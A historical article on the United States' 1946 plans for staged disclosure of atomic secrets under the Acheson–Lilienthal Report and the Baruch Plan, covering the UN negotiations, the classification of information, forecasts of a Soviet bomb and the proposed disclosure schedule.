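# Staged disclosure of atomic secrets in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan

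## The American proposals of 1946 for international control of atomic energy

In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international body take charge of every atomic activity that could lead to a bomb. The American government would give that body its atomic secrets in stages, releasing each portion only when governments had completed a further step in setting up control. This arrangement is called staged disclosure. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which the State Department published in March 1946, contained the technical and organisational reasoning for the proposal. The Baruch Plan, which the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented at the United Nations on 14 June, turned that reasoning into a diplomatic offer that included penalties for violations. The Soviet Union never accepted the offer, and it tested its own bomb in 1949.

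### From the Washington declaration to the UN Commission

On 15 November 1945, three months after American aircraft bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, President Harry Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, declared that they would seek international control of atomic energy. They argued that atomic weapons had placed "means of destruction hitherto unknown" in human hands, that no adequate military defence against them existed, and that no single nation could keep a monopoly on them.

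The claim that the American monopoly was temporary matters most for the question of secrets, since a country that is going to lose its monopoly anyway gives up less by sharing what it knows. It was also the claim most open to dispute. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, recorded both sides. Some people held that the mass of knowledge and experience behind the bomb was too great for any other country to reproduce, and that few countries had the industry for it. Sceptics replied that competent scientists everywhere already knew the principal findings, that every nation wanted the same industry for ordinary reasons, and that the incentive to try was overwhelming. The report agreed with the sceptics.

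In December 1945 the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers met in Moscow. The Soviet side put atomic energy last on a long agenda and then, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, surprised the American Secretary of State, James Byrnes, by accepting his proposal for a United Nations commission with one change, that the commission would answer to the Security Council in matters affecting security. This change had large consequences because the Soviet Union, as one of five permanent members, held a veto in the Security Council, while the General Assembly decided by majority and most of its members stood closer to Washington than to Moscow.

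The General Assembly created the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (the UN Commission, from here on) on 24 January 1946. The voting record for the UN General Assembly's *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems Raised* (1946) gives 47 votes in favour and none against. The resolution, whose text stands in the UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946), gave the new body four subjects for proposals:

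- the exchange of basic scientific information for peaceful ends
- control of atomic energy, so that nations would use it only peacefully
- the removal of atomic weapons, and other weapons of mass destruction, from national armaments
- effective safeguards, meaning inspection and other measures to protect states that kept an agreement from states that broke it

The resolution also provided that the UN Commission's work "should proceed by separate stages", with success at each building "the necessary confidence of the world" before the next began. All the powers thus accepted the principle of stages before anyone had drafted a plan. This committed them to fairly little, because the rule concerned the Commission's work and did not assign any of the four subjects to a particular stage. A delegation could cite it in support of an early ban on weapons about as easily as a late one.

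Twelve states sat on the UN Commission: the eleven members of the Security Council and Canada, which had a seat even when it was not on the Council. Under the rules of procedure, a simple majority of members decided every question, so no state had a veto. But the UN Commission reported to the Security Council, where the five permanent members could veto decisions.

### The authors of the Report

Byrnes had already begun to prepare an American position. On 7 January 1946 he appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, to study controls and safeguards. Its other members were Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had run much of the country's wartime science; General Leslie Groves, who had commanded the Manhattan Project; and John McCloy, a former Assistant Secretary of War. At their first meeting they concluded that nobody could judge safeguards without a plan, and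 that the UN Commission would expect the Americans to bring one.

On 23 January 1946 the Acheson committee appointed a Board of Consultants to write a plan for international control. David Lilienthal chaired it. He was also chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public corporation that ran dams and power stations. Three members came from industry: Chester Barnard of New Jersey Bell Telephone, Charles Thomas of the chemical company Monsanto and Harry Winne of General Electric. The fifth was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bomb. The Department of Energy's historians credit him with the plan's central idea, an international authority that would do atomic work itself.

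The five worked for more than seven weeks, visited Los Alamos and the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and had unlimited access to the facts. By their own account, they started far apart and expected only to list alternatives with the strengths and limits of each, but they finished in unanimous agreement. Acheson's committee sent the Report to Byrnes on 17 March with a covering letter. Byrnes published both as a basis for discussion and expressly declined to call them policy.

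### How uranium becomes a bomb

The Board's plan rested on some physics, which its members thought any layman could follow. The nuclei of the heaviest atoms release energy when they split, a process called fission. A neutron, one of the particles that make up a nucleus, can cause the split, which releases more neutrons. If enough of those strike other nuclei, the process sustains itself as a chain reaction. Engineers can hold the reaction steady in a reactor (called a "pile" in 1946) and draw heat from it. In a bomb, the reaction grows uncontrolled within a fraction of a second.

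Uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction, but ordinary uranium will not explode. Fewer than one in a hundred of its atoms are uranium-235, the variety that a uranium bomb needs. Mined uranium can be turned into an explosive in two ways. One way is to separate the uranium-235 from the rest, which is hard because the varieties behave almost identically in chemical reactions. The Oak Ridge plants that did this were enormous and used vast amounts of power. The other way is to put uranium in a reactor, where part of it turns into plutonium, a different element that can be extracted chemically. Uranium-235 and plutonium are both fissionable material, meaning they can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb or a reactor. Thorium, another heavy metal, cannot start a chain reaction on its own, but it can also yield an explosive if there is a fair quantity of uranium to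 start the process.

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report concluded that international control was feasible because atomic energy came only from uranium, with thorium as a supplement, and geologists believed that rich deposits occurred only under special conditions. If atomic energy might one day come from clay or iron, the report argued, control would be nearly hopeless. It judged that monitoring uranium and thorium would be enough for the next decade or two.

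That forecast has held up only in part. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report doubted that people would ever reproduce on earth the fusion of light nuclei that powers the sun. The United States exploded a fusion device in 1952, but it needed a fission bomb to set it off, so uranium remained necessary. The forecast was less accurate about geology. Summerscales (2026) notes in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, a history written for the Los Alamos laboratory, that by the 1950s prospectors had found uranium to be much more abundant than experts had believed, and that control of the mines no longer looked workable.

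### Ownership instead of inspection alone

Most people who thought about the bomb in 1945 wanted nations to outlaw it and send inspectors to check compliance. The Board started with the same idea but gave it up because the peaceful and military uses of atomic energy involve most of the same steps. A mine, a separation plant or a reactor looks the same whatever its owner intends to do with the product, so inspectors would have to determine the intentions of a government that might be hiding them.

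The Board had an estimate that a single diffusion plant in national hands would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people of every rank as well as meters and accounts. Someone would also have to keep track of where scientists and technologists worked, and probably students too. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else would. The Board doubted that able people would take the job, since policing and auditing offered "a motive pathetically inadequate" to the task. Inspectors who did no research would also soon fall behind the engineers they were inspecting, and could not look intelligently for a factory whose working principle they had never heard of.

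Even a government that signed in good faith would fear that its neighbour had not, and that fear would give it a reason to start a secret programme. The Board saw this rivalry as the central problem and doubted that any improvement in inspection could deal with it.

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed changing what counted as a violation. If only an international body may lawfully mine uranium, any national uranium mine breaks the agreement, and nobody needs to find out what the mine is for. The report called the opening of such a mine a "red light" and applied the same reasoning to reactors that make plutonium. Inspection remained a vital part of the plan, but inspectors would only have to look for forbidden plants, without judging the purposes of permitted ones. Other states would also learn of a violation early, while they still had time to respond.

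This is a strong argument about detection, but it does not show that great powers would give up their mines and plants to obtain it, and the Board said openly that it had not tried to settle questions of negotiation. Later experience partly supports the argument. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, mainly inspects and oversees nationally owned atomic industries, roughly the arrangement the Board had rejected. Unlike the 1946 plan, it has lasted. But Summerscales points to countries, including India and Pakistan, that took foreign help for peaceful atomic work and went on to build weapons.

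### The Authority and its powers

The Board proposed an international body called the Atomic Development Authority. The Authority would control uranium and thorium from the mine onwards, and it would own or run the plants that made fissionable material. Although the plan aimed to abolish atomic weapons, the Authority would also research atomic explosives. The Board reasoned that the making of such explosives was still at an early stage, that ignorance of what might be possible was itself a danger, and that a body guarding against secret bombs should understand them before anyone else did.

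The Authority's monopoly covered only dangerous activities, which the plan defined as any atomic activity that could become a step towards a bomb. These included mining uranium and thorium, producing fissionable material and working on explosives. All other activities counted as safe, and nations, universities and firms could carry them on. The leading example was the use of radioactive substances in medicine, biology and chemistry, from which the Board expected great benefits, perhaps including treatments for cancer. This division kept the Authority's task manageable and let countries join the scheme without being shut out of the science.

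The Authority could not run reactors or separation plants without knowing how to build them, and in 1946 that knowledge was largely American and secret, so the plan required the United States to disclose it. In their covering letter, Acheson and his colleagues stressed that the disclosure could come in progressive stages. The Board had also required that any plan leave a country such as the United States relatively secure if the plan collapsed.

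### Baruch at the United Nations

On 17 March 1946, the day the Acheson committee forwarded the Report, Truman asked Bernard Baruch to represent the United States on the UN Commission. Baruch, a seventy-five-year-old financier, had advised presidents since the First World War. He wanted to write his own plan and disliked being constrained by a document the public had already read, but after several months of argument he adopted most of it. According to the Department of Energy, his main change was to call for definite punishments for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. He presented the plan at the Commission's opening meeting on 14 June.

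Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, instead proposed a convention that would prohibit the possession, production and use of atomic weapons. Measures to ensure compliance would follow once the convention was in force. He also refused any weakening of the veto.

The two sides had proposed opposite sequences, and the UN Commission could not decide between them. At the end of July one of its committees turned to a question that looked easier, whether control was technically possible. Scientists from the twelve countries met almost daily in August, and on 26 September their committee unanimously adopted a report which found no basis in the available scientific facts for supposing that effective control was not feasible. The Soviet member attached a reservation, saying that the committee's information was "limited and incomplete" and that most of its conclusions were therefore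 hypothetical. The report itself acknowledged that the information was limited. The Americans proposed to release much of the missing information later, so the delegates were weighing a system of control without having seen all the facts on which it depended.

From October the delegates examined each stage of the industry, from the mines to the reactors, to determine what safeguards it required. On 13 November they resolved to report to the Security Council by 31 December, because the membership would change with the new year. On 5 December Baruch introduced a resolution containing the American recommendations and pressed for a decision. Gromyko asked for more time, and by late December the Soviet delegate was not taking part in discussions of the draft.

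### The vote of 30 December 1946

The UN Commission voted on the afternoon of 30 December at Lake Success, New York. Kihss's *New York Herald Tribune* report, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (1946), lists the ten states in favour: the United States, Britain, France, China, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

This vote took place in the Atomic Energy Commission, although some later accounts place it in the Security Council. Baruch's motion was that "The Atomic Energy Commission" adopt the draft as its report and submit it to the Council. Twelve states took part, but the Council had eleven members, and Canada, which voted in favour, held no Council seat that year. The Council received the report afterwards and was still discussing it on 14 February, at the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947).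 Sources also differ on the date of the vote. The Department of Energy gives 31 December, which is the date on the report, but Kihss's dispatch and a cable home from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), both dated 30 December, describe the vote as having taken place that day.

Kihss called the outcome a triumph for the American plan and described the veto over punishments as "the only major item of divergence". The Australian cable gives reason to doubt that the veto was the only major disagreement, because it lists among Gromyko's main objections that a decision to prohibit atomic weapons should be the first step, which concerns the order of the whole scheme. The triumph was also limited. An abstention could not stop the report under the UN Commission's rules, but the Soviet Union could block any resulting action in the Security Council, and the Department of Energy's historians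 regard the plan as a dead letter by early 1947.

The UN Commission continued its work for a time and adopted a second report in September 1947. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *United Nations Atomic Energy News* (1947) records that this time the Soviet Union voted against and Poland abstained. The Commission's chairman sent a third report to the Security Council with a letter of 26 May 1948, and it was on the agenda of the Council's 325th meeting on 22 June (UN Security Council, *Trois-cent-vingt-cinquième séance*, 1948). That November the General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6, with the Soviet Union voting against. Soviet scientists had been working on a bomb throughout the negotiations, helped by information from spies at Los Alamos. They exploded their first on 29 August 1949, and Truman announced the test to the American public on 23 September.

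## What was secret and what disclosing it was expected to cost

By the time Byrnes published the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, the United States had already given away one valuable secret, that an atomic bomb would work. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* counts the bombing of Hiroshima as the first declassification of atomic information and the bombing of Nagasaki as the second, because Nagasaki revealed that plutonium would also make a bomb. A government that wanted its own bomb no longer had to fear spending money on something that could not be built. It still had to learn how to make one, and what the United States would lose by sharing that knowledge depended on which parts it shared and how soon other countries would have worked them out anyway.

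### Theory, know-how and the design of the bomb

In 1946, American officials distinguished between scientific theory, know-how and the design of the bomb. Theory included the nuclear properties of uranium and plutonium and the conditions for a chain reaction. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, as reproduced by Atomic Archive, the Board of Consultants described theory as knowledge that people could pass on by word of mouth, by formula or in a written note. Know-how was practical knowledge that the Board thought engineers and workers could gain only by building and running plants. The Acheson committee treated the design of the bomb separately because the Authority could do most of its work without it.

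The Board thought that theory alone could save a rival time by ruling out methods that could not work, settling the design features that depended on it, and letting a government start parts of the programme together that it might otherwise have to do in sequence. Even so, the Board thought that a country with all the theory would need a major programme "surely lasting many years" to produce a weapon.

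Some Americans thought written secrets mattered little compared with know-how. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* quotes one of them, a man named Read, who doubted that the Soviet Union had enough capable people to build or run a uranium separation plant. He argued that even with the exact blueprints of the American plant, the Soviets would not "live long enough to build one of these things."

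### Plants, ore and bombs

The Board attributed the American monopoly to knowledge and physical facilities. Its list of facilities included the bombs, the stocks of fissionable material, the uranium supplies, the Los Alamos laboratory, the separation plants at Oak Ridge and the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington. Britain and Canada shared some of the theory, know-how and raw materials, but they had no such plants and no bombs.

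The Board treated material assets and knowledge differently because a government can move plants and stockpiles on a timetable over years, but it cannot take back a formula once a foreign physicist has read it. Talks at the UN Commission would not move any uranium, bombs or factories. The Board argued that if the plan collapsed during the transition, the United States would still be in a favourable position, which would depend more and more on "material things" and less on keeping other people ignorant.

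The American stock of atomic bombs was much smaller than most people assumed. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the Baruch Plan, puts it at around 7 at the end of 1946 and 13 a year later. In January 1946 an American war plan had named 17 Soviet cities as targets and called for 98 bombs, with another 98 in reserve. The planners did not know how few bombs there were, because the Army kept the figure even from parts of the military that would have had to use them. Disclosing the number would not have helped Soviet engineers build a bomb, but it might have changed the Soviet government's view of how much it had to fear while it built one. Zaidi and Dafoe list the size of the stockpile among the things that negotiations could have revealed.

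### The Committee on Declassification

The Army had begun to sort its secrets before the Board of Consultants started work. Scientists wanted more freedom to publish, and the companies that had worked on the bomb wanted the Army to release their wartime reports. According to *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, a history from the Department of Energy's Office of Scientific and Technical Information, Groves responded in early November 1945 by asking his scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, to draft a policy. Tolman assembled a Committee on Declassification of seven scientists, including himself and Oppenheimer.

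The Board dated the committee's report to December 1945, but Quist dates the first report to 17 November and the second to 20 January 1946. Quist does not mention a December report, and neither does John Manley, a Los Alamos physicist who later helped to run the system and described it in *Physics Today* in 1950. The Board's description of three categories of information fits the November report.

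The members assumed that there would be no international control, and asked which secrets the United States should release in its own interest. They saw good reasons for strict secrecy if war was likely within five or ten years, but thought it would weaken the country disastrously in the longer run, "perhaps twenty years hence", because it would hold back American science. One of their criteria for withholding an item was the danger that releasing it would weaken the American position in international discussions, so they also saw secrets as something to bargain with.

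The committee put each topic into one of three classes, which Manley set out with examples.

| Class | What the committee recommended | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| One | Release at once | Most instruments and techniques; the chemistry of fluorine; elementary chain-reaction theory; the general features of small reactors; most medical research |
| Two | Release eventually, at a date that depends on international events | Nuclear properties of certain critical isotopes (varieties of an element); theory and operation of the units that produced essential materials; theories of weapon efficiency |
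| Three | Keep secret until the threat of atomic war has really diminished | Weapon design, behaviour and use; production figures; stocks of material; key technological achievements |

The classes only roughly match the division into theory, know-how and bomb design. Bomb design was in Class Three, but the theory of how efficiently a weapon would use its material was in Class Two, along with some information about operating production units. The committee put production and stockpile figures in Class Three partly for a constitutional reason, to leave decisions about military policy to the President and Congress.

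### What the UN Commission needed to know

Byrnes had pointed out that nothing in the resolution creating the UN Commission compelled the United States to give it information. The Board agreed, but replied that the Commission could not begin its work without the essential facts. Delegates would have to understand the peaceful uses of atomic energy, judge the proposed safeguards and weigh alternatives. They would also need to know enough to recognise that "no relevant or significant matters have been withheld." This last requirement is demanding, because a delegate can be confident that nothing important is missing only if he knows roughly what there is to know.

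The Board compared the facts the delegates would need with the committee's list. Many of these facts were already public, and many others were in Class One. The rest were in Class Two, where they made up perhaps a third of the items. The delegates would need nothing from Class Three. The Board described the secret items as theoretical, largely qualitative and mostly concerned with peaceful applications, with "almost nothing of know-how" in them.

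This gave the Board a good argument for briefing the UN Commission. The committee had recommended eventually releasing Class Two for the sake of American security, even without an international agreement, so a briefing would release some information earlier than planned but would not surrender anything that American scientists wanted to keep secret for good. The argument was weak in one respect, because timing was the whole reason for having a Class Two. Manley defined it as information with a direct bearing on production or military use, and the committee wanted the date of its release to depend on how international relations developed.

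A third of the items is also not necessarily a third of the value, and the Board did not say which items it meant. Oppenheimer sat on both bodies, so the Board knew the list well, but its comparison was not an independent check on the committee's judgement.

### Two estimates of the cost

The covering letter to the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Acheson, 1946), signed by Acheson, Bush, Conant, Groves and McCloy, estimated how much time the first disclosures could save a country developing atomic weapons. These disclosures were the facts that the UN Commission, the Security Council, the General Assembly and national legislatures would need to discuss the plan. If a country already had the industry, scientists and raw materials to develop atomic weapons within five years, disclosure "might shorten that period by as much as a year."

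The committee seriously doubted that any country other than Britain or Canada could carry out such an intensive programme. It thought that the disclosures would not appreciably shorten a programme spread over a considerably longer period. An unusually capable rival would therefore gain at most one year, and the committee probably expected the Soviet Union to gain less.

The Board wrote that it was not possible "to give a reliable estimate" of how much time a rival would save by learning the American theory. The rival might save no significant time, or perhaps "a year or so". This depended on the rival's plans and existing knowledge, and the Board had no information about either.

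Both documents mention a year, but the committee gave it as an upper limit for a particular case, whereas the Board gave it as one possibility and set no limit. The Board was also discussing theoretical knowledge in general, not just the selection that the UN Commission would receive. Neither body estimated how much a rival would gain from know-how or the design of the bomb, which would probably have been far more useful. The plan postponed those disclosures until the Authority was operating, when controls would presumably have made a secret programme harder.

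### What Moscow already had

The Soviet government had two important sources of information that did not depend on the UN Commission. One was a history of the Manhattan Project by Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist, which the War Department released on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Officials hoped that releasing selected facts would make it easier to protect the rest. Groves also wanted to justify the project's cost.

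Smyth and Tolman wrote rules for what the Smyth Report could contain. Every item had to be important for understanding the project or useful to American scientists. It also had to be something competent scientists already knew, or could work out once they knew the project had succeeded. Finally, it had to have no real bearing on the production of bombs, or be something that fifteen people, no more than five of them senior, could discover within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory. The rules excluded any description of how the bomb was constructed.

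The last rule measured a secret by the time a rival would save, as the Acheson committee did seven months later. But Smyth and Tolman applied it to one item at a time, whereas a foreign reader received all the items together, with an account of which approaches the Americans had pursued. Zaidi and Dafoe report that the Soviet secret police had the book translated and printed 30,000 copies. Soviet officials also compared the book's first two editions and noticed that Groves had removed a reference to the unforeseen "poisoning" of the Hanford reactors, in which fission products absorb neutrons and suppress the chain reaction. The translation helped the Soviet project in early 1946, when its engineers were struggling to build their first experimental reactor and to separate uranium on a large scale, although Groves had believed the book would be of little use to them.

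Spies gave the Soviet Union details of the bomb's construction, which Smyth had left out and the Acheson committee planned to disclose last. In the Cold War International History Project (1994), the historian David Holloway described a Soviet intelligence report that drew on information from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had come to the Manhattan Project from Britain. The report described in detail the plutonium bomb tested in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet project, and Yulii Khariton, who ran its weapon design, based the first Soviet bomb on it. In 1992 the Russian atomic ministry had a journal issue containing the report withdrawn because publishing it might breach the treaty against spreading nuclear weapons.

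Only a few people in the compartmentalized Soviet project saw the spies' reports. Kurchatov's deputy later credited Kurchatov's successes to scientific intuition, but some of Kurchatov's own reports on the intelligence, once published, showed that he had relied on detailed knowledge of American work. A public briefing at the UN Commission would have reached many Soviet scientists who never saw the spies' reports, and would have given Kurchatov another way to check them. The spies' success therefore reduced the likely harm from the first disclosures but does not prove that there would have been none.

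### How long the monopoly would last

The value of the secrets also depended on how soon the Soviet Union would build a bomb without American help. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes how American policymakers, officers and scientists obsessed over this question. In surveys in September 1945, about 70 per cent of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although 90 per cent doubted that the United States could keep it for long.

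Groves gave various figures, but from November 1945 he usually said twenty years. Bush and Conant had advised in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Board said only that the situation would have changed profoundly in five to twenty years, a range that included Groves's usual figure but not Bush and Conant's. Forecasts still varied widely in 1948. Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010), a blog post collecting them, reports that many scientists expected a Soviet bomb in 1952, some expected it in 1970, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff expected it in the mid to late 1950s. According to the post, the Air Force was the only institution to get the date right.

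Groves based his forecast partly on Soviet industry, which he considered backward and short of precision engineering. Zaidi and Dafoe cite a calculation by the researcher Carl Shulman that Soviet economic output in 1946 was roughly fourteen times the total cost of the Manhattan Project, which makes Groves's reasoning look less persuasive. A poor country could pay for a bomb if its government put the project ahead of almost everything else.

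Groves also based his forecast on uranium supply. The United States and its allies were secretly buying up the world's uranium, and in December 1945 he claimed they controlled 97 per cent of output. He thought the Soviet Union had only low-grade ore and could not exploit it quickly without a revolution in extraction. But he regarded the buying programme as a state secret, so people who heard his forecast could not examine one of its main assumptions. Bush and Conant thought the Soviet Union could find high-grade ore, but secrecy rules limited how far they could press the point. Groves's view shaped Truman's belief in early 1946 that the monopoly would last a long time.

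Groves, Bush and Conant were nevertheless able to sign the same letter about the effects of disclosure, because its estimate depended on how long the Soviet programme would take. Groves expected a long programme, and the letter said that the first disclosures would hardly shorten one. On Bush and Conant's forecast, about two and a half years were left in March 1946, so saving a year would shorten the remaining time by two-fifths. By the letter's reasoning, Groves had the least reason to object to the first disclosures, because he expected the monopoly to last longest. He had a much stronger reason to object to the later ones, since releasing know-how would put at risk an advantage that he expected to last for decades.

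### The test of August 1949

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report is dated 16 March 1946, about three years and five months before the first Soviet atomic test. American intelligence agencies were tracking the Soviet project poorly, and the historian Houghton describes their shock when they learned of the test in September 1949.

Groves's estimate of twenty years was about sixteen years too long. The four years in the Bush and Conant memorandum ended in September 1948, eleven months before the Soviet test, so that estimate was far closer, though slightly early. It was less accurate if "catch up" meant matching the American arsenal, which held more than 100 bombs by 1949. The test came before the earliest date in the Board's range. By the Acheson committee's estimate, a capable rival starting in March 1946 would have finished in March 1951, or in March 1950 with the help of the first disclosures.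 The Soviet Union finished more than six months before the earlier date, but it had a head start, because Kurchatov's project began in 1943 and sped up after Hiroshima.

We cannot tell from the length of the Soviet programme how much the first disclosures would have shortened it, because the United States never made them as the Board had planned. The Board had declined to give an estimate because it did not know what a rival already knew, and the Fuchs material shows how much that gap in its knowledge mattered. The early test is compatible with either a small or a large saving of time. More theory would have saved very little time if Soviet progress in 1946 depended mainly on uranium and on building reactors, but it could have saved months, or perhaps the full year, if Soviet scientists were still choosing between methods.

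The first Soviet test also does not settle the argument about know-how. The bomb used plutonium, which comes from reactors, so it did not test Read's claim that the Soviets could not copy a uranium separation plant. The Soviets did show that a country could build an atomic industry without receiving American know-how through an international body, but spies and the Smyth Report had helped them, and nobody can say how they would have done without that help.

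The later disclosures became less likely while the UN Commission was still meeting. The Atomic Energy Act, signed in August 1946, forbade sharing information with other nations on the industrial use of atomic energy until Congress declared, by joint resolution, that effective international safeguards existed.

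## The disclosure schedule in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report

In the Atomic Energy Act, Congress required safeguards to be in place before the United States shared industrial knowledge, but an international body could not safeguard an industry it did not understand. The Board of Consultants had faced this problem in March 1946 and answered it with a schedule under which the United States would release each portion of knowledge when the Authority needed it for its next task. The Board had not wanted to write the schedule, but the Acheson committee demanded it. Two of the committee's members, Bush and Conant, had been thinking about the problem since 1944.

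### From openness to stages

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr was among the first to press for international control of atomic energy, and he proposed no stages. He met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and begin talks on control. He also wanted a complete exchange of information. As Zaidi and Dafoe note, he did not say in what order this should happen, how anyone would verify it, or what would become of the existing plants and weapons. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a Department of Energy history, Bohr knew that the Soviets had been aware of the project since 1942, and he expected them to do all they could to catch up. If he was right, not telling them protected very little. Roosevelt and Churchill rejected his idea when they met at Hyde Park, New York, in September.

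Bush soon learned that Roosevelt had been settling post-war atomic relations with Churchill without consulting the Americans who had studied the subject. On 25 September he raised this with Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, and described the conversation in his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944). Bush thought the President wanted the United States and Britain to keep the subject to themselves and use it to control the peace of the world. He feared this would drive the Soviet Union to extraordinary secret efforts and lead to a clash, perhaps twenty years later. He believed complete scientific interchange among all countries would make a secret race much less likely. He offered to draft a short statement with Conant, and Stimson accepted gratefully, though he doubted Roosevelt would give it serious attention.

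Their memorandum of 30 September proposed sharing scientific information with all countries, keeping only manufacturing and military details secret, and letting an international organisation carry out inspections. According to the Department of Energy's Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI), the organisation would have had unimpeded access to atomic laboratories, industrial plants and military facilities throughout the world. Neither Bush nor Stimson forwarded the proposal to Roosevelt. It distinguished what the United States could share from what it should keep secret, but set out no steps for sharing the secret information later.

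Bush proposed a staged sequence in November 1945, when Byrnes asked him for a policy paper a week before Truman's meeting with Attlee and Mackenzie King. As OSTI describes the paper, all nations would first open their research laboratories to foreign scientists. If that went well, they would exchange information on practical matters such as industrial uses while setting up an inspection system. Finally, they would all agree to use atomic energy solely for peaceful purposes. In Zaidi and Dafoe's account, the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses in the last stage. On either account, the Americans would begin by sharing the knowledge they could most easily spare and would keep their weapons until inspectors were at work.

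Byrnes asked what the United States would do with its bombs in the meantime. In *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*, Bush and Groves (1945) tentatively suggested that the factories keep making explosive material. At a good moment in the talks, the government could announce that it would store this material as bars for later use in power stations instead of assembling it into bombs. Inspectors could verify this once a workable inspection system existed. The United States would lose only the ability to use the material in bombs without a period of preparation, and other countries would have somewhat less fear of sudden attack. Bush and Groves did not say what would happen to bombs that the Army had already assembled.

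Bush largely drafted the declaration that the three leaders issued on 15 November, which adopted the principle of successive stages. Two State Department officials, Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky, then led the drafting of a proposal for the Moscow conference. It followed Bush's plan except that a later stage could begin before an earlier one was complete, a change Zaidi and Dafoe call crucial. Under Bush's plan, a long dispute over inspection would have held up every later stage. The change would have let governments keep exchanging information during such a dispute, but the United States might then have shared industrial knowledge before any inspectors were in place.

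Members of Congress feared that atomic information would be released before adequate safeguards existed. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for a House of Representatives subcommittee, reports that Senator Arthur Vandenberg and others repeatedly obtained assurances from Truman that this would not happen. The text the ministers agreed on in Moscow kept the stricter wording of the November declaration, which required each stage to succeed before the next began. The Americans had pressed hard for this wording, and according to Wu, the Soviets accepted it mainly in exchange for the link between the UN Commission and the Security Council.

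### The committee's demand for a timetable

The first draft that the Board showed the Acheson committee, in early March 1946, contained almost nothing about the transition from an American monopoly to international control. It named a survey of raw materials as a necessary first step and left the rest open, although Conant had already told the Board that stages would be needed.

Conant, Bush and Groves led the objections. Bush argued that the United States had sent its soldiers home so quickly that the bomb had become its main source of military strength, while the Soviet Union had kept large armies. Bringing control into force in a single step, he argued, would leave the Soviet Union militarily superior.

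Acheson, by contrast, wanted stages in order to find out whether other governments would keep their word. In the account that Wu quotes, he expected the organisation to move to its next phase once everyone was "playing pool", and to go no further if the first phase revealed bad faith. He also expected crises with the Soviet Union, some unconnected with atomic energy, that might wreck the plan halfway, and he did not want the United States to have surrendered its lead by then. Groves asked for the most explicit stages possible, to show "where the American people would come out if someone suddenly doublecrossed them."

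Bush also thought that clear stages would make the plan more acceptable. Wu suggests that Bush may have had foreign governments in mind, since a definite schedule would make them more confident that the Americans meant to give up their monopoly. But Bush and Acheson agreed that the details should be left to the American negotiator.

The Board's members were unhappy, and Lilienthal questioned whether the group was competent to lay down stages at all. According to the history that Wu quotes, the members had no illusions about Russia and accepted that the change must come in orderly steps, but they objected to the tactics. They thought a schedule written in Washington, unlike stages that emerged from negotiation, would imply distrust of other countries and make the whole plan look American. They gave in because somebody else would have written the section if they had refused. Both sides agreed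 that the new section should treat stages only in a "speculative way", and that its purpose was "to give the report the ring of reasonableness."

The Board signed its final text on 16 March, about nine days after showing the committee the first draft. In that time it wrote a section that had to satisfy two different ideas of what stages were for. For Acheson, a stage was a test, and a government that failed it would receive nothing more. For the Board, a stage was mainly a point at which the Authority became ready for new work and needed the knowledge to do it. The two ideas lead to the same schedule when everything goes well, but not when, say, the Authority is ready for its next task while Washington and Moscow are quarrelling over Germany. In that case, the United States could pause disclosure under Acheson's idea but would have to continue it under the Board's.

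### Four disclosures and three transfers

Acheson's covering letter set out the schedule most clearly. It described one sequence for releasing information and another for handing over physical things, without matching them stage by stage. The two sequences fit together because the Board insisted that the Authority must have all the practical and theoretical information bearing on a field when it started work there.

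| When | Knowledge the United States releases | Physical control that passes to the Authority | What the United States still holds if the plan collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the UN talks and the debates in national legislatures | What people need in order to judge whether the plan would work | None | All its bombs, plants, ore and fissionable material; know-how; bomb design; most of its secret science |
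| When governments establish the Authority | Most of the remaining science | Raw materials | Bombs, plants and fissionable material; know-how; bomb design |
| When the Authority takes up industrial production | The technology and know-how for that work | Production plants | Plants on American soil, though the Authority owns them; bomb design; any bombs it has not yet given up |
| When the Authority takes up research on explosives | How to build the bomb | Explosives | Experienced people and the Authority's plants on American soil, while other countries have similar plants on theirs |

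The letter gave no dates and referred to "at least" four points, so negotiators could have divided the releases more finely. The first release would have gone to national legislatures as well as the United Nations, so in practice it would have been public. The Acheson committee's one-year estimate applied only to this release.

The second release was probably much larger, since it covered most of the science still secret once the talks had succeeded. Neither the committee nor the Board estimated what the United States would give up by making it. Formally, the knowledge would go to the Authority and not to governments. But the Board wanted the Authority to recruit its staff internationally, with much weight on fair distribution among nations, and wanted governments to be thoroughly informed of its work at all times. A Soviet physicist on the staff would have learned what the Authority learned.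 The United States therefore had to treat each release to the Authority as a release to every member state.

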